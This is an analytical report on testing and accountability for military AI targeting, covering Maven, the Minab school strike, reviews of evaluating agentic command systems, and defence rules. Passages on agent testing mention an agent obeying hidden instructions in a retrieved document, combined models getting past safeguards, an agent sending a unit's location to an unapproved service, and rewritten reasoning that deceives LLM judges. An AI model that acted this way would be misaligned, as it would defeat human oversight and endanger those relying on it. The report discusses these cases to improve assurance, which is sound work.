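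An improvement is plausible because the software removes a common cause of failure. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these figures come from people involved in the war, not from a controlled trial, and may not all measure the same thing. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 40 before the pilot finds a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is 45 per cent of launches, or 75 per cent of the drones that reached a target. A unit that reports the first figure for its old drones and the second for its new ones will greatly overstate the benefit. The best pilots may also get the new software first, which would make it look more effective than it is. To measure the software's effect, a unit could install it on a randomly chosen half of its drones and record every launch.

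Even a perfectly measured hit rate would not show how often the pilots choose lawful targets. As in Anthropic's simulated launches, a hit means only that the drone followed the vehicle somebody had chosen. Suppose that pilots launch 1,000 drones and mistakenly choose civilian vehicles for 100 of them. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, the drones hit 15 civilian vehicles and 135 military ones. At 75 per cent, they hit 75 civilian vehicles and 675 military ones. With the software, the drones hit five times as many vehicles, but one in ten of those vehicles is still civilian.

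Guidance software can also remove a chance to correct a mistake. A pilot with a working radio link may notice a red cross at the last moment and turn away. If the link has failed and the software is steering, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

Software that proposes targets would need a separate test that counts how often it wrongly flags ambulances and other civilian vehicles. According to Chatham House, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month to help identify targets and put them on a map. That figure doesn't measure how often the identifications are right.

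### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme described earlier. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system combines radar signals, drone and satellite pictures, intercepted communications and other sources into one view of the battlefield. A commander can then pick a target and receive suggestions for which unit should attack it and with what weapon.

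Klare also reports that Anthropic's Claude model was added to Maven in late 2024, and that users can ask the combined system for ranked lists of targets, such as missile batteries. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from providing services after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", and said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

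According to a White House count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, although news organisations had documented destroyed civilian buildings. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 1,000 strikes came in the first 24 hours. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. These figures measure speed, and no comparable figure for accuracy is public.

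### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The building stood on land that had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The death toll varies between sources. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali, reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva first said 150 students had died. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gives Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths and quotes a journalist who said nobody had independently confirmed them. In April the prosecutor in Minab put the final toll at 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre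 Past Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, which is close to the prosecutor's count.

President Trump initially blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and unnamed officials soon told reporters that it had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September a senior official cited the continuing inquiry and said that the country "does not target civilians".

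Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation into the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on and that it had no updates. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a separate intelligence review had also been delayed.

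A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the mission's report is not binding. Its conclusion concerns the duty to check a target, which applies whether or not software chose it.

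In the more detailed explanation, unnamed officials said that US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although it had visibly changed. An analyst noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder, this database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the site several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

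According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall between the school and the base was standing by then, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground, so a picture from 2019 should have shown a school. Old imagery alone cannot explain the strike unless the picture was older than reported or too poor to show these details. People may also have seen what the database entry led them to expect.

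Other checks might have caught the mistake, but they were missing or may not have been used. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had been cut from ten people to one, and officials said no such team reviewed the site. The US military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. The school had a website and appeared on online maps.

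### Did a model choose the school?

Nothing published so far proves that a model chose the school. Officials told Bloomberg that the site, with its uncorrected label, was fed into Maven along with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. That wording does not show whether a language model, a simple sorting rule or a person moved it up the list. Other officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology, and blamed human error. Chatham House wrote later that month that no use of AI in planning or carrying out the strike had been confirmed.

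Bloomberg's later account says some staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality.

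These statements can all be true. The software may have met every requirement in its contract while its users depended on a check that nobody had asked for. Testers could have found this misunderstanding before the war by asking operators what they expected Maven to catch and then testing it with an out-of-date record. The operators' trust fits the experiments on automation bias, although those experiments cannot show what happened in this case.

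Vals AI later found that several models marked the school when asked to find targets in satellite pictures. This does not show what Maven contributed either, because in the officials' account the site entered Maven already labelled as military. To find that out, investigators would need Maven's logs from before the strike, including the records it received, the software version, its recommendations, and the name of whoever approved each step.

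### Why accuracy in war is seldom known

To calculate how often a targeting system is right, someone has to find out what each target really was. The Royal Air Force could do this for the Tornado because the aircraft was its own. The investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses from both countries. After most strikes, the attacker has only an overhead picture of a damaged building or vehicle. The people who could identify the dead may be under fire or have reasons to lie, and the attacker may not believe them even when they tell the truth.

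After a strike, the attacker's analysts usually begin by checking whether the weapon hit the intended point and destroyed the building or vehicle. By this measure, a precise hit on a school that was targeted by mistake is a success. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon at first defended it as a strike on a terrorist threat. It admitted the mistake about three weeks later, after journalists had traced the driver's movements and interviewed his colleagues. Without their work, the strike might still be recorded as a correct identification.

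Such assessments can also affect later targeting. Klare reports that the combined Maven system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a report records "naval facility destroyed" for a building that was a school, the next list is based on false information.

Errors that become public are not a representative sample. Minab drew attention because so many children died, the building was easy to recognise, and commercial satellites had photographed it for years. A mistaken strike on one man in a truck may leave nothing that a reporter can check. Counting only known errors would therefore underestimate the error rate, while investigating only strikes that drew complaints would probably overestimate it. A fair estimate requires a random sample of strikes, including those that everyone regards as successful, and investigators who can reach the sites.

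Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy. An enemy could exploit a published weakness, and details of how an army identified a target may expose an informant. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and an outsider often can't tell which reason applies. A government could give independent reviewers access to classified records and publish only the error rate and the method, which would reveal much less to an enemy than a list of the system's weaknesses.

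Even an accurate measurement of a system's performance soon goes out of date, because the enemy adapts. Jamming lowered the hit rates of Ukrainian drones, so engineers added guidance software, which gave the other side a reason to try smoke, decoys and better camouflage. A system that marks people by their phones becomes less reliable when people swap or share phones. A team that takes three months to investigate a sample of strikes will have measured how the system performed against methods that the enemy may since have abandoned.

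### A perfect model and an old database

Suppose a model reads every record without error. A commander asks for the 1,000 most important military sites in a region. The database labels all 1,000 as military, but 1 per cent of those entries are out of date, and the sites are now schools, clinics or homes. The model's answer is correct according to the database, but it includes ten civilian sites.

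If testers score the model against the same database, it gets 100 per cent. A larger test gives the same score with a narrower margin of error, and a better model cannot score higher. A second database doesn't help if somebody copied the old entry into it, because the two entries will match. A faithful explanation would be that the model listed the site because it was recorded as a "naval facility", which is true and could still reassure a hurried officer.

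An analyst can find the mistake only by comparing the record with more recent information. If it takes an analyst half an hour to study a new picture and search public maps, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Software that prepares the list in minutes does not shorten this work unless it also does the checking.

Software can do some of the checking. A rule could block any target whose last confirmed identification is more than a few months old until a person has reviewed new evidence, and engineers could easily verify such a rule. It would need a reliable date for the identification itself, because a recent photograph attached to an old label could make the record look current. It would also delay strikes on many genuine targets, so commanders under pressure might ask to switch it off.

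A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that, since Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that the function has already caught some. The number caught does not show how many it missed, but testers could estimate this by planting several hundred records known to be out of date among several thousand good ones and counting how many of each the software flags. The planted records would have to include hard cases, such as a school inside the old boundary of a base, and not just sites where the building has disappeared.

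## Reviews of testing practice and rules: how mature the methods are

Planting out-of-date records in a targeting system is a simple test, but someone has to require it, pay for it and know how to run it. Several recent reviews have examined whether armed forces can do such testing, and the answer depends heavily on the type of system.

### What 240 testing practices assume

Richard and colleagues' August 2026 study of agentic systems in command and control is the most detailed review. That June, the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing", and Richard and colleagues wanted to know what such testing could establish.

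They screened 26 documents on testing AI or autonomous systems, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. For each method, they asked what must be true of a system for the method to work, and grouped the answers into eight assumptions.

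The drone classifier satisfies most of these assumptions because it labels one picture at a time and stores nothing between pictures. An agentic system chooses its own steps and often keeps a memory, and Richard and colleagues argue that this weakens all eight assumptions.

Testers assume that a system's behaviour is bounded, which lets them sort it into classes and test a few cases from each. Suppose an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class, test only the first and miss the danger of the second.

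Testers also expect to specify the inputs, but an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea chooses which radars and sonars to query. If a tester simulates a storm and the agent's accuracy falls, the storm may have degraded the sensors, or it may have led the agent to consult worse ones. The agent could also retrieve a document containing hidden instructions and follow them, even if the document passed a format check.

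The assumption of fixed connections fails when a system gains tools or partners after certification. If another country joins a coalition, for example, its agent brings its own rules of engagement and limits on sharing secrets. The list of tested connections is then out of date, and it may be unclear which country is responsible for what the combined system does.

Statistical tests rely on repeatability, which means that trials under the same conditions are independent draws from a stable process. Two headquarters that give a planning agent identical information may get different plans, because each step builds on the one before. Testers can measure this variation by running the agent many times. Memory is a harder problem because it can make the runs depend on each other. If an agent stores a lucky guess in its first run and reuses it in the next 299, its 300 successes may provide little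 more evidence than one, and the rule of three would give a much too optimistic bound on its failure rate.

An agent's memory also limits how long test results stay valid. Testers normally treat results as valid until somebody changes the system. The naval agent passes its picture of the situation from one watch to the next, including its own inferences, which the incoming officer cannot distinguish from observations. After a month, the agent may behave differently than it did when tested, even though its software version is the same and no rule requires a new test.

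An agent's objectives may also change during a campaign. The change may be a good response to new intelligence or a misreading of what the commander wants, and the output looks the same in both cases. A tester who scores the agent against its original objective will penalise the good responses, and one who accepts any change will miss the misreadings.

A system is composable if tests of its parts reliably predict how the whole will behave. Three agents may each produce a sound plan, one for supplies, one for strikes and one for reconnaissance, but the combined plan fails if the three assume that the same unit is in different places. Combining models can also defeat their safeguards. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by using either one alone.

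People who promise human oversight assume supervisability, meaning that an operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it. An officer who must approve troop movements as fast as an agent proposes them has the least time to check each one when the fighting is heaviest. The officer's approval rate is poor evidence of good oversight, because it rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking.

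### Narrower claims that testers could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that publicly documented methods cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if current methods mature.

Testers can start by limiting the mission. The claim that an agent can propose supply routes in one region, using five named databases, is much easier to test than the claim that it is safe for command and control. Developers of driverless cars already limit their claims to specified roads, weather and speeds. However, Richard and colleagues warn that the conditions of war are harder to list in advance.

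Testers also have to judge the agent's whole sequence of actions, because an agent can take a dangerous step and still give a good final answer. For example, an agent might send a unit's location to an unapproved service and then produce an excellent supply plan, and a tester who read only the plan would pass the agent. People cannot read thousands of these sequences, so developers use language models as judges. The judges are not yet reliable enough to certify a system. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Another study found that rewriting an agent's reasoning, without changing its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

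Developers can enforce some rules while the agent runs. A checker could block any command that would release a weapon without a recorded approval, much as a runtime monitor enforces an aircraft's minimum altitude. Such checks work for rules with exact terms but not for an order such as "support the main effort".

To detect a change in an agent's behaviour, testers first have to measure how much it normally varies by running the agent repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory. If the agent completes a task in 70 to 80 of every 100 runs, a later score of 74 is unremarkable, but 50 needs investigation. Investigators can then change one item in the agent's memory and rerun the agent to see whether that item was responsible. Correcting the fault may be harder than finding it, because other agents may already have copied a false report or based plans on it.

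Testers can plant a known error in one agent's message and follow it through the rest of the group. They often struggle to tell whether a new way of coordinating agents helps. In seven of ten recent designs, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Richard and colleagues also recommend buying models from several suppliers, because agents built on the same model can fail together.

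Some of the evidence can only be gathered while the system is in use. One suggestion is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, give it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in service. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to expire under stated conditions, and a named person or office to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The armed forces would then have to keep renewing the decision to field an agent instead of making it once.

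The review covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already do better, and the reviewers found their interviewees through personal contacts. The reviewers inferred how badly existing methods fail on agents in command and control from how the methods and the agents work, rather than measuring it. This reasoning is convincing for memory, because a system that stores new information can change without a software update, but it is less clear how much the other assumptions matter in practice. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The review also does not explain how to show that operators can supervise an agent, although armed forces promise human oversight as well as testing.

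### Written guidance and actual practice

Earlier reviews mostly dealt with simpler systems. In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring and sustaining AI. The few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, had been added to larger programmes already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

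The Pentagon has since published much more guidance, including the 2025 guidebook on test stages. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the office running a programme could apply such guidance. They invented two programmes, one that recommends targets using images, radar and intercepted signals, and one for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They worked through the planning documents each would need.

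The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, Lugo and Davis rated it "explicit" on one topic and "partial" on four.

| Topic | Rating for the targeting system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is not fully built into the core instructions |
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for recording where data came from, checking labels and tracking versions |
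| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | How far performance must fall before retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review to confirm that operators can override the system |

Testing got the best rating because Lugo and Davis asked whether officials could find clear instructions. Richard and colleagues asked the harder question of whether following such instructions would show how an agent will behave once deployed. A team could do everything the guidance requires and still produce results that go out of date within weeks. The ratings are one analyst's judgements about documents available in November 2025, and they cover only the planning stage.

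The missing records would matter most after a mistake. If the targeting system marked a school as a target, and nobody could link the software release in use to its data and weights, investigators might not be able to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a tampered model or an ordinary software flaw.

Programme managers also use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that an AI system can reach level 7, with a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add separate checks on whether the system serves its commanders' goals, how well it has been tested, who oversees it, how good its data are, and whether its operators are ready. These criteria are mostly qualitative,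 so two assessors could disagree about whether a system has passed.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

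Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. The sample was also small. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent across all projects. The evidence of a staffing shortage is clearer. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

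### What the rules require

A rule can require evidence of how a system performs, or only that people follow a procedure. The main military rules include some requirements of each kind, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough.

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing to show that an autonomous weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or if it can't, stop or ask for further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers have to evaluate it again. The directive requires this evidence but sets no acceptable error rate. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary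 can waive this review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

The directive is about weapons, and a system such as Maven only recommends targets to people. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system would require a new definition, rule changes, and new doctrine and training. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and urged officials to use it to tighten the definitions.

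Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in 2024. The directive sets a process requirement by making named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. It also applies the ministry's principle that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. "Demonstrably" implies that project teams need evidence, but the principle is too general to determine how many trials they should run.

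Aviation's proposals are more specific. Under EASA's learning assurance, developers would have to show, among other things, that their data cover the operating envelope, and check the version of the model that runs on the aircraft's computer, which may be compressed. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have worked together since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and certifying machine-learning systems. Like DO-178C, it is a process standard, so following it would give a regulator evidence to inspect at each step but would not prove that a product is safe.

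The regulator's independence matters as much as the wording of the rules. An airline cannot waive EASA's requirements to save time, whereas a defence ministry can set aside the many requirements it writes itself.

### Adopting new models within 30 days

The Department of War's (2026) new AI strategy, set out in a memorandum of 9 January, created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. An article in War on the Rocks reports that this authority covers testing, and that the strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board's authority seems to cover the directive's testing rules too.

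The argument for speed is that delay also leads to deaths. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said barriers in areas including testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. When he announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, he said war was changing faster than the process that supports it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

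This argument is serious because authorising a system for a secure government network can take 12 to 18 months, and a company may release several new models in that time. Troops who wait for a fully tested drone may have to fight with one that the enemy has already learned to jam. War on the Rocks criticises the new policy but agrees that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago.

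Its main objection is that the Pentagon has reduced its capacity to test while demanding faster adoption. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In May 2026 the department increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation. The department relies largely on benchmarks the suppliers provide. It also often lacks the contractual right to train AI on data from its own operations, a problem that good planning for data rights could prevent.

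The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for reliable and controllable AI, standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts. But according to War on the Rocks, it did not make any office responsible for assurance or fund the work. Rushed deployment could also eventually slow adoption, according to the same article, because operators stop using tools they have learned to distrust. That may happen when errors are obvious, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that operators may keep trusting a tool whose errors are hard to notice.

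The Pentagon has recognised that it needs faster testing. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in asking for a common system for testing AI models from any developer. Peck reports that the system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. It should also simulate failing networks, attack the models automatically to find weaknesses, and give no supplier an advantage. Such a system would answer one of the critics' complaints by letting the government produce its own results instead of relying on the suppliers'.

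It could also make the 30-day target less of a problem. Suppose testers want to show that a model wrongly marks protected sites less than once in 1,000 cases. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 independent cases without an error. If an analyst takes half an hour to establish the right answer in each case, the work takes 1,500 hours, or about a month for nine analysts. Once the answers exist, testers could run the next model on the same cases within days, if the cases remain secret and still resemble current conditions. Thirty days is therefore enough for some valuable tests prepared in advance, but too short to find out whether operators gradually stop checking the model's advice, or how an agent behaves after months of accumulating memory.

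### The UN talks

International rules are even less specific about testing. Since 2017 a UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, so it is hard to say which weapons any testing rule would cover.

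The principles that the treaty's members adopted in 2019 make risk assessment part of designing, testing and deploying weapons. The expert group's 2023 report adds that, when necessary, states should limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. If a weapon cannot comply with international law, states must not deploy it. Limits on time and area make a weapon's effects easier to predict, because it will encounter fewer untested situations. But neither text specifies a test method, a number of trials or an acceptable error rate, so two countries could follow the same texts and accept very different evidence.

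In November 2026 the treaty's review conference allowed two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal status undecided. Armed forces usually keep test results secret, so even if states agree on a binding text that requires testing, they will still have to decide who may inspect the results.
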